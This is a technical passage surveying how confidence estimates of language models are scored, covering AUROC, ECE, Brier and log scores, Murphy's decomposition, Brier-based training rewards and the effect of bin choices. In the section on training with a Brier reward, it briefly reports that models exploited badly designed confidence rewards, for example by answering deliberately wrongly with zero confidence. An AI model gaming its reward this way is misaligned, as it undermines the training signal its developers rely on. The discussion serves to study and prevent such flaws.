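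In the study, the language model was right on 54% of the cases where the conventional model had low confidence, 74% where it had medium confidence and 65% where it had high confidence. This may explain why logistic regression did so badly, since it can only give each measurement an effect that always rises or always falls. The additional measurements raised AUROC from 0.533 to 0.710, so the replacements aren't recalibrations of a single score.

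In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) report a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration. They collected 347,496 answers from six reasoning models. They trained detectors on 10,000 questions and tested the detectors on about 52,000 questions from other datasets in medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning.

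The best AUROC, 0.672, came from a text classifier that takes the model's entire reasoning as input. The best ECE, 0.148, came from a version of the same classifier that also uses how the reasoning divides into steps. This version ranked practically as well, with an AUROC of 0.670. The difference of 0.002 is much smaller than the variation in results between the six models, which was 0.03 to 0.04.

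Across all ten methods in the main comparison, those with a higher AUROC tended to have a lower ECE, with a correlation of about −0.8, so these results don't suggest a trade-off either. The model's stated confidence, for example, had the worst ECE, 0.279, and the second-worst AUROC, 0.603.

The way Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the detectors is better evidence for a trade-off. In early experiments, choosing settings only by AUROC often produced very poor calibration, so they switched to a weighted average, 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE). This probably kept methods that are good at only ranking or only calibration out of the final results. A developer could instead choose settings by AUROC and then fit a strictly increasing map to the detector's scores, which would lower the calibration error without affecting the ranking, provided labelled answers from similar questions were available.

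A third case comes from Ou and colleagues, who tested two scores that use the same token probabilities. Sequence probability is their product, while perplexity corrects for length. The results for Qwen3-1.7B are:

| Task | Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, answer only | Sequence probability | 0.676 | 0.524 |
| Trivia, answer only | Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.739 |
| School mathematics, with reasoning | Sequence probability | 0.708 | 0.694 |
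| School mathematics, with reasoning | Perplexity | 0.644 | 0.053 |

On both tasks, the score that ranks better also has the larger ECE, but the better-ranking score differs between the tasks. The way each score is converted to a confidence can explain this. Perplexity ranges from 1 to infinity, so it can't be used directly as a confidence. Valentin and colleagues use its inverse, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and is never lower than their product.

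If the trivia results use the same conversion, perplexity was bound to look more overconfident than sequence probability, because it gives higher confidence and the model got most of the questions wrong. On mathematics, the model was right about 70% of the time, but its answers included long chains of reasoning. Multiplying hundreds of token probabilities gives almost 0, so sequence probability had an ECE close to the model's accuracy. The ECEs therefore depend mostly on answer length and the model's accuracy, and are weak evidence of which score would be better calibrated after Platt scaling.

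### The dispute over which property should lead

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark to report a calibration score next to its main result, and reviewers to treat a missing one as a flaw in the method. They are concerned about users who read a stated percentage, and also about automated systems in which a confidence determines whether a program acts, asks the user or stops. No person looks at a ranked list in such a system. An agent that compares each confidence with a fixed threshold would behave like the user who accepted all ten of A's answers.

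Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's example of two models that are each right 90% of the time shows a difference in ranking, although they call it calibration. A constant confidence of 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated for either model but pick out no errors. They recognize elsewhere that predicting the overall accuracy can push ECE toward zero, and they point out that the Brier score, which depends on both ranking and calibration, doesn't reward this.

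They also argue that poor calibration damages research, because researchers use confidences to filter data and choose training examples. Whether it does depends on the selection rule. Keeping the most confident 10% of examples requires only a good ranking, while keeping all examples with confidence above 0.9 requires calibration.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that calibration is inadequate as the main criterion, and their first example is the constant detector. They also object that calibration depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model is right on 90% of geography questions and 30% of law questions, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A detector that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated on the whole test but off by 0.3 on each subject.

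Their own illustration of this point is less convincing. They select only the answers the model got wrong and show that the calibration error there is above zero. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would fail that test if it gave any of those answers a confidence above 0, because the selection uses the labels the detector is supposed to predict. A fairer test would measure calibration within groups that a user can identify in advance, such as questions on the same subject.

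AUROC and ECE also don't test whether confidence scores are logically consistent. Answering "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires knowing both who directed the film and where he was born. Confidence in the full answer therefore shouldn't exceed confidence in the birthplace when the director is given. Matta and colleagues found that sampling agreement broke this rule on 31% of such questions. Some of these violations could be due to chance, since a share based on 16 sampled answers has a standard error of about 0.12 when its true value is 0.6. Stated confidence broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions, but mainly because nearly all its values were close to 1.

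Sampling agreement was better on both ranking and calibration than the two alternatives they tested, so their measurements don't show a conflict between them. The stronger evidence against relying on calibration alone therefore comes from the clinical study and from the simulation by Yona and colleagues, where half of the right answers were lost despite almost perfect calibration.

A developer who has labelled answers from the intended use should usually choose a detector by its ranking, because a simple correction can fix the scale afterwards, but no correction of the same score can add missing information. This argument is weaker when the labels come from a different use. In Srey and colleagues' tests with Ministral, the average ECE on questions about little-known subjects was 0.353 without recalibration, 0.260 with recalibration maps fitted on general trivia, and 0.138 with maps fitted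 on similar questions. The scale can also shift with the wording of a conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models express more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A buyer of a finished system who has no labels can't correct either problem, so the calibration of the confidences as delivered matters as much to that buyer as their ranking.

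## Scores that reward ranking and calibration together

Some measures get worse when either the ranking or the calibration gets worse. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness label:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. In the ten-answer example, detector A scores 0.349, B 0.24 and C 0.20, so A has the worst Brier score despite having the best AUROC. Almost all of A's total comes from its four wrong answers, which add between 0.83 and 0.92 each before the division by ten. Its six right answers together add less than 0.01.

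The logarithmic score, or log loss, is the average of −ln *s* for right answers and −ln(1 − *s*) for wrong ones. It puts the detectors in the same order, with 1.115 for A, 0.673 for B and 0.587 for C. Unlike the Brier score, it has no upper limit. A gives answer 1 a confidence of 1.00. If that answer were wrong, A's logarithmic score would be infinite, while its Brier score would rise by only 0.1. This is a problem for stated percentages, because models often state 100% for wrong answers.

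### Why the true probability gets the best expected score

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the detector gives it a confidence *s*. The expected squared difference is

*p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*² = (*s* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on *s*, so the expected score is lowest at *s* = *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.6, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.40 at 1. A measure with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, because the slope of its expected value, −*p* ln *s* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*), is zero only at *s* = *p*.

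The plain distance between confidence and label is not a proper score. Its expected value is *p* + *s*(1 − 2*p*), which falls as *s* rises whenever *p* is above 0.5. The best confidence for the 60% answer would then be 1, which gives an expected distance of 0.40, compared with 0.48 at a confidence of 0.6. This is why the overconfident detector A had a slightly better average distance than C.

### Murphy's decomposition

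The same algebra splits the Brier score into parts. Suppose a detector uses a limited number of scores. Let *w*ₖ be the share of answers with score *s*ₖ, *q*ₖ the share of those answers that are right, and *b* the base rate. With *q*ₖ in place of *p*, the mean squared difference at one score is (*s*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² + *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ), so

Brier = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*s*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² + Σₖ *w*ₖ*q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ).

The first sum is the calibration term, the square of the RMS calibration error. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, call the second sum refinement. It can be split again. The *q*ₖ average to *b*, so Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *b*)² equals Σ *w*ₖ*q*ₖ² − *b*², and therefore

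Σₖ *w*ₖ*q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ) = *b*(1 − *b*) − Σₖ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *b*)².

The last sum is the resolution, which measures how far the share of right answers varies between confidence levels. Putting the pieces together gives

Brier = calibration term − resolution + *b*(1 − *b*).

Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973. According to *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026), a forecaster named Sanders had already found the first split. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that resolution also equals the variance of the confidences after perfect recalibration. Recalibration can therefore remove the calibration term, but the resolution limits how low the Brier score can then go.

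| Detector | Calibration term | Resolution | *b*(1 − *b*) | Sum of the parts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in two bins of five | 0.157 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.357 | 0.349 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

C scores better than B by 0.04, which is exactly C's resolution. A has the same resolution as C in these two bins but scores poorly because of its calibration term.

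Detector A's parts add up to 0.357 instead of 0.349 because its scores differ within each bin. The remainder is the variance of the scores within the bins minus twice their covariance with the labels, or 0.0002 − 0.0080 = −0.0078. Within each bin, A's right answers tend to have higher scores, and the binned formula does not account for this. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, reports remainders of up to about 0.002 with 350 predictions per agent and ten bins. A's remainder is almost 40 times the within-bin variance in magnitude, which contradicts the paper's description of the remainder as bounded by that variance. The parts also depend on the choice of bins.

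Similar decompositions exist for other proper scores. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proves such a decomposition for all Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error. For the logarithmic score, the base-rate term becomes the entropy of the labels and the resolution becomes the mutual information between score and label. For C, this mutual information is 0.673 − 0.587 = 0.086 nats.

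### Resolution and AUROC

Resolution and AUROC both measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, but only AUROC depends on the order of the scores. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case, a detector that assigns 0 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one. Its resolution is the highest possible, *b*(1 − *b*), but its AUROC is 0. The reversed order raises the calibration term to 1. Swapping C's two scores likewise leaves its resolution at 0.04, but lowers its AUROC from 0.708 to 0.292 and raises its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.36.

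Resolution also depends on the base rate. If the test contained ten copies of each wrong answer, C's AUROC would stay the same but its resolution would fall from 0.04 to 0.011. Comparing resolutions is therefore safest when the detectors score the same answers.

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but different resolutions, even on the same answers and with their scores in the right order. Suppose six of ten answers are right. One detector gives a low score to two of the four wrong answers and a high score to everything else. Another gives a high score to three of the six right answers and a low score to everything else. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but their resolutions are 0.090 and 0.069. The share of right answers in the first detector's low-score group is 0, which is 0.6 below the base rate, while the share in the second detector's high-score group is 1, which is 0.4 above it. Resolution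 squares these distances, so it is higher for the first detector even though that detector isolates fewer answers.

### An average over decision thresholds

The Brier score is also proportional to the average loss from using confidences to decide which answers to accept. In Hand's setup, accepting a wrong answer incurs a loss of *c*, and withholding a right one incurs a loss of 1 − *c*. A user who takes the confidences at face value accepts an answer if its confidence *s* is above *c*. If *c* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, a wrong answer incurs a loss of *c* whenever *c* is below *s*, which averages *s*²/2. A right answer incurs a loss of 1 − *c* whenever *c* is at or above *s*, which averages (1 − *s*)²/2. Both averages are half the squared difference between *s* and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so the Brier score is twice the average loss.

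In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) trace this result to work from 1966, though their version omits the factor of two. They also show that the logarithmic score averages the same costs with weights of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which emphasize users for whom one kind of error is far worse than the other.

This average uses the same thresholds for every detector, so it avoids Hand's objection to AUROC. It also penalizes scores that lead users to the wrong decision. With detector A, every user whose threshold is below 0.91 accepts all ten answers, and the average loss is 0.174, compared with 0.12 for B and 0.10 for C.

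Critics in medicine object that many of these thresholds are implausible. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that doctors deciding on a biopsy, for example, care only about a narrow range of risks. Flores and colleagues discuss this argument and respond with a version of the Brier score that averages over a chosen range of thresholds. Suppose users consider accepting a wrong answer between 4 and 19 times as bad as withholding a right one, so that *c* lies between 0.8 and 0.95. B and C then both withhold every answer and have the same average loss of 0.075, so C's advantage disappears. A's average loss is 0.30. A developer who knows the likely range of thresholds should prefer the restricted average, because the full Brier score can reward improvements at thresholds nobody will use.

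### An audit of three confidence signals

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) used Murphy's decomposition to compare verbalized confidence, probes (classifiers on hidden states) and sampling agreement. They preregistered their hypotheses and the rules for judging them. The study covered five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and six question sets, three on facts and three on mathematics. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions, 100 of them for testing.

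For verbalized confidence, the models chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which Ghosh and colleagues mapped to fixed probabilities. For sampling agreement, each model answered every question ten times. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The researchers trained them to predict whether the ten answers would disagree more than usual, rather than whether an answer would be right.

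The researchers had predicted that sampling agreement would have the lowest ECE, followed by the probes and then verbalized confidence. The ECEs were 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, with no clear difference between them, as the 95% interval for the gap between the highest and lowest included zero. But these values came from different sets of questions, because some signals were missing or unusable for some combinations. In a follow-up run, Ghosh and colleagues compared the signals on the 842 test questions for which all three were available. These questions came from ten of the 30 combinations, and the models answered 28% of them correctly.

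| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Ranking the detectors by ECE reverses their order by Brier score. Sampling agreement has a calibration term 0.006 higher than verbalized confidence, but its resolution is 0.032 higher, a difference about five times as large. Always predicting the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.202. Sampling agreement improves on that by 28%, and verbalized confidence by 15%.

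Verbalized confidence has a low ECE here because its values stay near the base rate, as detector B's do. In nine of the ten combinations, it never exceeded 0.50 after recalibration. But when the researchers asked the models for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 87% of the replies were 90 or higher. The low ECE therefore reflects the recalibration, which Ghosh and colleagues did separately for each combination, so it doesn't show that people can trust the confidence these models state.

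Recalibration probably affected the resolutions too. It gives higher confidences to combinations with easier questions, so part of each signal's resolution may come from differences in difficulty between question sets. The correlation between verbalized confidence and the probes' scores was 0.09 before recalibration and 0.83 after it. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the higher correlation mostly to these differences in difficulty.

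Verbalized confidence also changed with the wording of the request. The researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between any two of three formats, but the highest was 0.25. In the third format, the models could answer or pass, gaining one point for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one. They passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

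On 9 of 11 factual combinations, a simple classifier that used only the words of the question predicted disagreement about as well as the probe did at the earliest layer where the probe became informative. The probe's signal at that layer may therefore reflect the type of question more than anything the model had computed.

The study supports using resolution or the Brier score alongside ECE, but it is weaker evidence about which signal is best in general. All the models are small, old and from one family, and the comparison that favours sampling agreement was not the preregistered test. Sampling agreement also takes about ten times as much computation.

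### One number for two faults

A Brier score doesn't show what is wrong with a detector. Suppose C's scores were 1.0 and 0.6 instead of 0.8 and 0.4. Its calibration term would be 0.04 and its resolution would still be 0.04, so its Brier score would be 0.24, the same as B's. But subtracting 0.2 from every score would fix C's calibration, while no correction would help B.

The base-rate term also makes it difficult to compare models. For a model that is right 95% of the time, a constant confidence of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, much lower than C's 0.20. One remedy is to report the improvement over such a constant, as in the audit's 28% and 15%.

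Researchers can avoid the main problem by reporting the parts of the Brier score separately. *Foresight Arena* does this for its forecasting agents, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on prediction markets, does it for Claude Opus. The second study also compares each pair of models only on markets that both predicted, and bootstraps the differences between their squared errors on each market. With separate parts and paired comparisons, the Brier score works well as an overall result, and readers can still see whether a detector needs recalibration or more information.

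### Training with a Brier reward

Because the Brier score is proper, developers can also use it to train a model to state its confidence. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually rewards only correctness, so it does not penalize overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training with this correctness-only reward raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

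Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error from the usual reward:

reward = *y* − (*s* − *y*)².

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model does best by stating confidence *p*, and the expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer. The reward formula also follows from the threshold argument. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a quiz that gives 1 − *t* points for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so answering has a positive expected score when *p* is above *t*. Averaging the points over all *t* and doubling the result gives exactly this reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over thresholds.

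The correctness part is essential because, with the Brier score as the only reward, a model could get a perfect result by answering every question wrongly with a confidence of 0. Too much weight on the squared error causes a similar problem. If the squared error counts double, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12 at best, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weight must not exceed 1 and reports that models exploited badly designed rewards on real datasets. Adding the logarithmic score to a correctness reward fails in the same way.

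Two studies allow a comparison between the combined reward and a reward for correctness alone. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

| Study and test questions | Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani, HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
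| Damani, HotpotQA | Combined | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Wang, mathematics | Correctness | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.311 |
| Wang, mathematics | Combined | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Wang, other subjects | Correctness | 43.9% | 0.642 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
| Wang, other subjects | Combined | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 | 0.311 |

Both ranking and calibration improved on all three sets, but calibration accounts for most of the gain on HotpotQA. A constant confidence of 0.62 would have lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to about 0.235, and the trained model reached 0.21. On Wang and colleagues' other subjects, the model's confidences still scored worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% for every answer.

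Wang and colleagues also tracked the measures during training and found that ECE fell while AUROC did not rise. This seems inconsistent with their final averages, where AUROC is higher than with correctness-only training. They attribute the slow progress to models initially stating only a few high percentages, since reinforcement learning can teach a model little about values it rarely tries. They therefore first trained the model on examples with a wide range of confidences. Reinforcement learning with the combined reward then raised AUROC on mathematics to 0.863 and lowered ECE to 0.086. Training on the examples alone roughly halved ECE on the other subjects but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

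The studies found conflicting effects on accuracy. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. It answered 53.9% of test questions correctly after training with the combined reward, compared with 63.8% after ordinary training. They got better confidences by fitting a small separate network to the model's hidden states with a squared-error loss, leaving the model's own training unchanged. This detector had an AUROC of 0.896 and an ECE of 0.096, compared with 0.857 and 0.105 for the confidences stated by the model trained with the combined reward. The detector needs the hidden states, so it can't be used by someone who can only read the model's replies.

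*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied Brier-type rewards to an agent that does household tasks in a text-based game. At each step, the agent states how likely it is to complete the task. Training cut the Brier score over all steps from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the version of the reward. But only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always stated a probability of 0.057 would have scored 0.054. As Hathidara acknowledges, much of the improvement came from learning the base rate.

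The ranking improved as well, with AUROC in the first three steps of each attempt rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. The household agent got better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but not at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. All four versions of the reward included a term that affected how widely the confidences were spread, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the Brier score. In a separate test on recorded attempts at online shopping tasks, six rewards for confidence produced AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping intervals. One of the six was the plain distance to the label, which isn't proper, and another used only the order of the confidences.

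## How the choice of bins changes the calibration error

The ECE for a given set of scores and labels depends on how many bins the researcher uses and where the bin edges lie. Wide bins can hide real calibration errors, and narrow bins can make chance variation look like calibration error.

### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose a detector gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.82, and 46 (92%) are right. It gives another 50 a confidence of 0.88, and only 39 (78%) are right. Its confidence is off by 0.10 in each group, and it ranks the two groups in the wrong order. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where the mean confidence and the share of right answers are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, an edge at 0.85 separates the groups, and the ECE is 0.10.

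A bin's gap multiplied by its share of the answers equals |Σ (*s*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)| / *n*, where the sum runs over the answers in that bin. Positive and negative differences within a bin cancel inside the absolute value, so merging two bins can never raise the ECE.

Using more bins can lower the ECE if the edges move. Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 0.88 and 98% of them are right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.92 and 82% of them are right. With ten equal-width bins, the edge at 0.9 separates the two groups, and the ECE is 0.10. With fifteen, both groups fall in the bin from 0.867 to 0.933, where their errors cancel, and the ECE is 0.

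With unlimited test answers, cancellation would be the only problem, and the ECE could never exceed the true calibration error. Real tests have few enough answers that chance also affects the ECE and can push it above the true error.

### Chance variation in small bins

Take a perfectly calibrated detector whose confidences are all close to *p*, and divide *n* answers into *B* bins of equal size. Each bin holds *n*/*B* answers, so its share of right answers has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)*B*/*n*). The average absolute deviation of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected ECE is therefore about

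√( 2*p*(1 − *p*)*B* / (π*n*) ).

The true calibration error is 0, so all of this is chance. At a confidence of 0.8, the formula gives:

| Answers | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

A perfectly calibrated detector would typically get an ECE of 0.09 from 200 answers in 15 bins, purely by chance. Halving this chance error requires four times as many answers or a quarter as many bins.

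Chance adds less to the ECE of a badly calibrated detector. Suppose a detector gives all 200 answers a confidence of 1 and each has an 80% chance of being right. No bin's accuracy can exceed its confidence, so bins with accuracy above 80% offset those below it, and the expected ECE equals the true error, 0.20. If the detector gives every answer 0.85 instead, the true error is only 0.05, but many of the 15 bins have accuracy above 0.85 by chance, which raises the expected ECE to about 0.09. That is barely above the 0.087 expected for a perfectly calibrated detector, so this test can detect the error of 0.20 but not the error of 0.05.

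The ten-answer example shows the effect of chance at its most extreme. The table below divides the answers into bins of equal size, keeping tied answers in the order of the original table:

| Bins | A: ECE | A: RMS error | B: ECE | C: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.355 | 0.396 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.367 | 0.497 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.591 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

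With one answer per bin, the ECE is the average distance between confidence and label. It rises from 0 to 0.48 for B and from 0 to 0.40 for C, although their scores exactly match the shares of right answers. A's ECE hardly changes, because nearly all its bins are overconfident, so A now has the lowest ECE of the three.

The RMS error is more sensitive to the choice of bins than the ECE. Splitting A's single bin into two raises its RMS error from 0.355 to 0.396 but leaves its ECE at 0.355, because both bins are overconfident. The two bins have gaps of 0.18 and 0.53. A single bin averages these gaps before squaring, which gives a lower result than squaring them first and then averaging.

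### How many bins to use

The two problems call for opposite remedies, since more bins reduce cancellation but increase chance error. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive limits for both. They assume that the calibration curve never changes by more than *L* times the change in confidence. Within a bin of width 1/*B*, the confidence can vary by at most 1/*B* and the curve by at most *L*/*B*, so cancellation can hide at most (1 + *L*)/*B*. The expected chance error is at most √(2*B* ln 2/*n*). For equal-width bins, the expected distance between the ECE and the true calibration error is therefore at most

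(1 + *L*)/*B* + √(2*B* ln 2 / *n*).

The first term falls as *B* grows and the second rises, so their sum is lowest when *B* is proportional to the cube root of *n*. The same holds for equal-mass bins, although their error limit has larger constants. A test with eight times as many answers should use twice as many bins, and its error limit then falls by half.

The formula is less useful for choosing a specific number of bins. With *L* = 1 and 200 answers, the best choice is 13, but the limit on the error is 0.45, which is larger than most calibration errors anyone would want to measure. Futami and Fujisawa also assume that scores vary continuously, so the limits don't apply directly to stated percentages or sampling agreement, which take only a few values.

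### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal parts, while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers. The difference is large when scores cluster. Detector A's scores are all between 0.9 and 1, so with ten equal-width bins, nine are empty and the result is the same as with a single bin. Ten equal-mass bins would each hold one answer.

Sparse bins are a particular problem for the RMS error. For a perfectly calibrated detector, each non-empty bin adds the average *p*(1 − *p*) of its answers, divided by *n*, to the expected squared error. This contribution doesn't depend on the number of answers in the bin, because a small bin's larger squared chance error exactly offsets its smaller weight.

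Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector scores 200 answers, 196 of them close to 0.99 and the other four at 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. With ten equal-width bins, each of those four is alone in its bin, and the square root of the expected squared calibration error is about 0.063. With five equal-mass bins of 40 answers, it is only about 0.018. Both methods fill five bins, but the equal-width bins give the four lower-scoring answers much more influence.

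The advantage disappears when the gaps aren't squared, because a single answer adds at most 1/200 to the ECE. The expected ECE in this example is about 0.013 with equal-width bins and 0.015 with equal-mass bins.

Equal-mass bins can hide calibration errors where answers are rare, because the bins there are wide. The lowest bin in the example runs from 0.55 to 0.99, so a serious error at low confidence could cancel against opposite errors near the top of the bin. The edges also change from one test set to the next, which makes reliability diagrams harder to compare. Equal-width bins keep the same edges, and each covers only a limited range of confidences.

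### Tied scores

Many detectors give the same score to many answers, so equal-mass bins may have to split tied answers. Detector B gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.6. If a program sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list in half, the tied answers stay in file order. The first five answers are right 80% of the time and the last five 40%, so each bin has a gap of 0.2 and the ECE is 0.2, instead of the 0 that a single bin would give.

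The result depends entirely on the order of the file. If the file listed the right answers first, the ECE would be 0.4. If each half contained three right answers, it would be 0. The average over all possible orders is 0.11. Real files often list one subject or question set after another, so splitting a tie can put easy questions in one bin and hard ones in another, and the difference in their accuracy is then counted as miscalibration.

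Splitting ties distorts the ECE most when a detector is well calibrated. If a detector gives many answers a confidence of 80% and 80% of them are right, splitting them across bins replaces a gap of 0 with several gaps that arise by chance. Answers with a stated confidence of 100%, however, add the same amount to the ECE no matter how a program divides them.

One solution is to choose the bin edges from the sorted scores and then put all answers with the same score in the same bin. Futami and Fujisawa define equal-mass bins this way. All of B's answers then fall into one bin and the ECE is 0, but the bins no longer hold equal numbers of answers.

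When scores have few possible values, a simpler method is to give each distinct value its own bin. Errors at different confidences then cannot cancel, and B and C get their correct value of 0. This method suits sampling agreement from ten samples and most stated percentages, which cluster on a few values. Rare percentages still produce noisy bins, but each has little weight in the ECE. The method fails for continuous scores such as token probabilities, because nearly every answer would get its own bin.

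Confidences stated as round percentages can fall exactly on bin edges, so the ECE also depends on which bin includes each edge. Suppose 100 answers have a stated confidence of 95% and 98 are right, while another 100 have a stated confidence of 100% and 97 are right. With 20 equal-width bins that include their upper ends, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.03. If the bins include their lower ends instead, the last bin runs from 0.95 to 1 and contains both groups, so the errors cancel and the ECE is 0.

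### Simulations with a known calibration error

Nobody knows the true calibration error in a real test, so we can't tell which bins give the closest estimate. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, therefore used simulations based on the published outputs of ten image classifiers, which used four network designs and three sets of photographs. For each classifier, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of confidences and another to the share of right answers at each confidence.

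The researchers could calculate the true calibration error directly from these two curves. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the curves and computed the calibration error of each with several methods. A method's bias is the difference between its average result and the true value. They used the RMS form of the error throughout because it gives more weight to very poorly calibrated predictions.

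The simulated data resembled the real data reasonably well. The usual binned error on the real outputs differed from the simulated average by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

Equal-mass bins had a smaller bias than equal-width bins on all three sets of photographs. The advantage was larger on the two sets where confidences clustered near 1 than on ImageNet, where they were more spread out. Roelofs and colleagues explain that equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and leave too few in the lower bins to estimate accuracy well. The example with 200 answers shows the same effect, so the advantage may be smaller for the ordinary ECE, which uses the absolute form of the error. Roelofs and colleagues leave that form to future work.

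The bias in the measured calibration error was largest for perfectly calibrated models. With 5,000 predictions and 15 equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated model could have a measured error of 2%. With 200 predictions, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed, so subtracting a fixed correction from every result would not work.

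The researchers also measured how often a test would detect miscalibration, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, the test reliably detected only errors above 10%. These figures come from simulated confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a detector whose confidences cluster together could need a different number of predictions. Even so, many tests of a few hundred answers probably can't confirm good calibration.

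### A rule that adds bins while accuracy rises

Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the lowest bias grows with the size of the test, but also depends on the confidences and the calibration curve. They therefore propose a rule that chooses the number from the data:

1. Start with a single equal-mass bin.
2. Increase the number of bins by one and recompute the share of right answers in each.
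3. Continue as long as this share never falls from one bin to the next higher one.
4. At the first fall, go back to the previous number of bins and compute the calibration error.

The rule assumes that the true calibration curve never falls as confidence rises, so a fall between bins must be due to chance and is a sign that the bins have become too small. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption by linking a rising calibration curve to a concave ROC curve, which they expect from models trained to maximize the probability of the right labels.

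For detector A, the rule stops at three or seven bins, depending on how a program divides ten answers into bins of slightly unequal size. The ECE is 0.367 either way.

In the simulations based on real models, the rule had the lowest bias overall. Its average absolute bias was 31% lower than that of a debiased estimator, which subtracts an estimate of the chance error. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models. When confidences were spread evenly and calibration was perfect, the best number of bins was four or fewer, and the rule gave too many.

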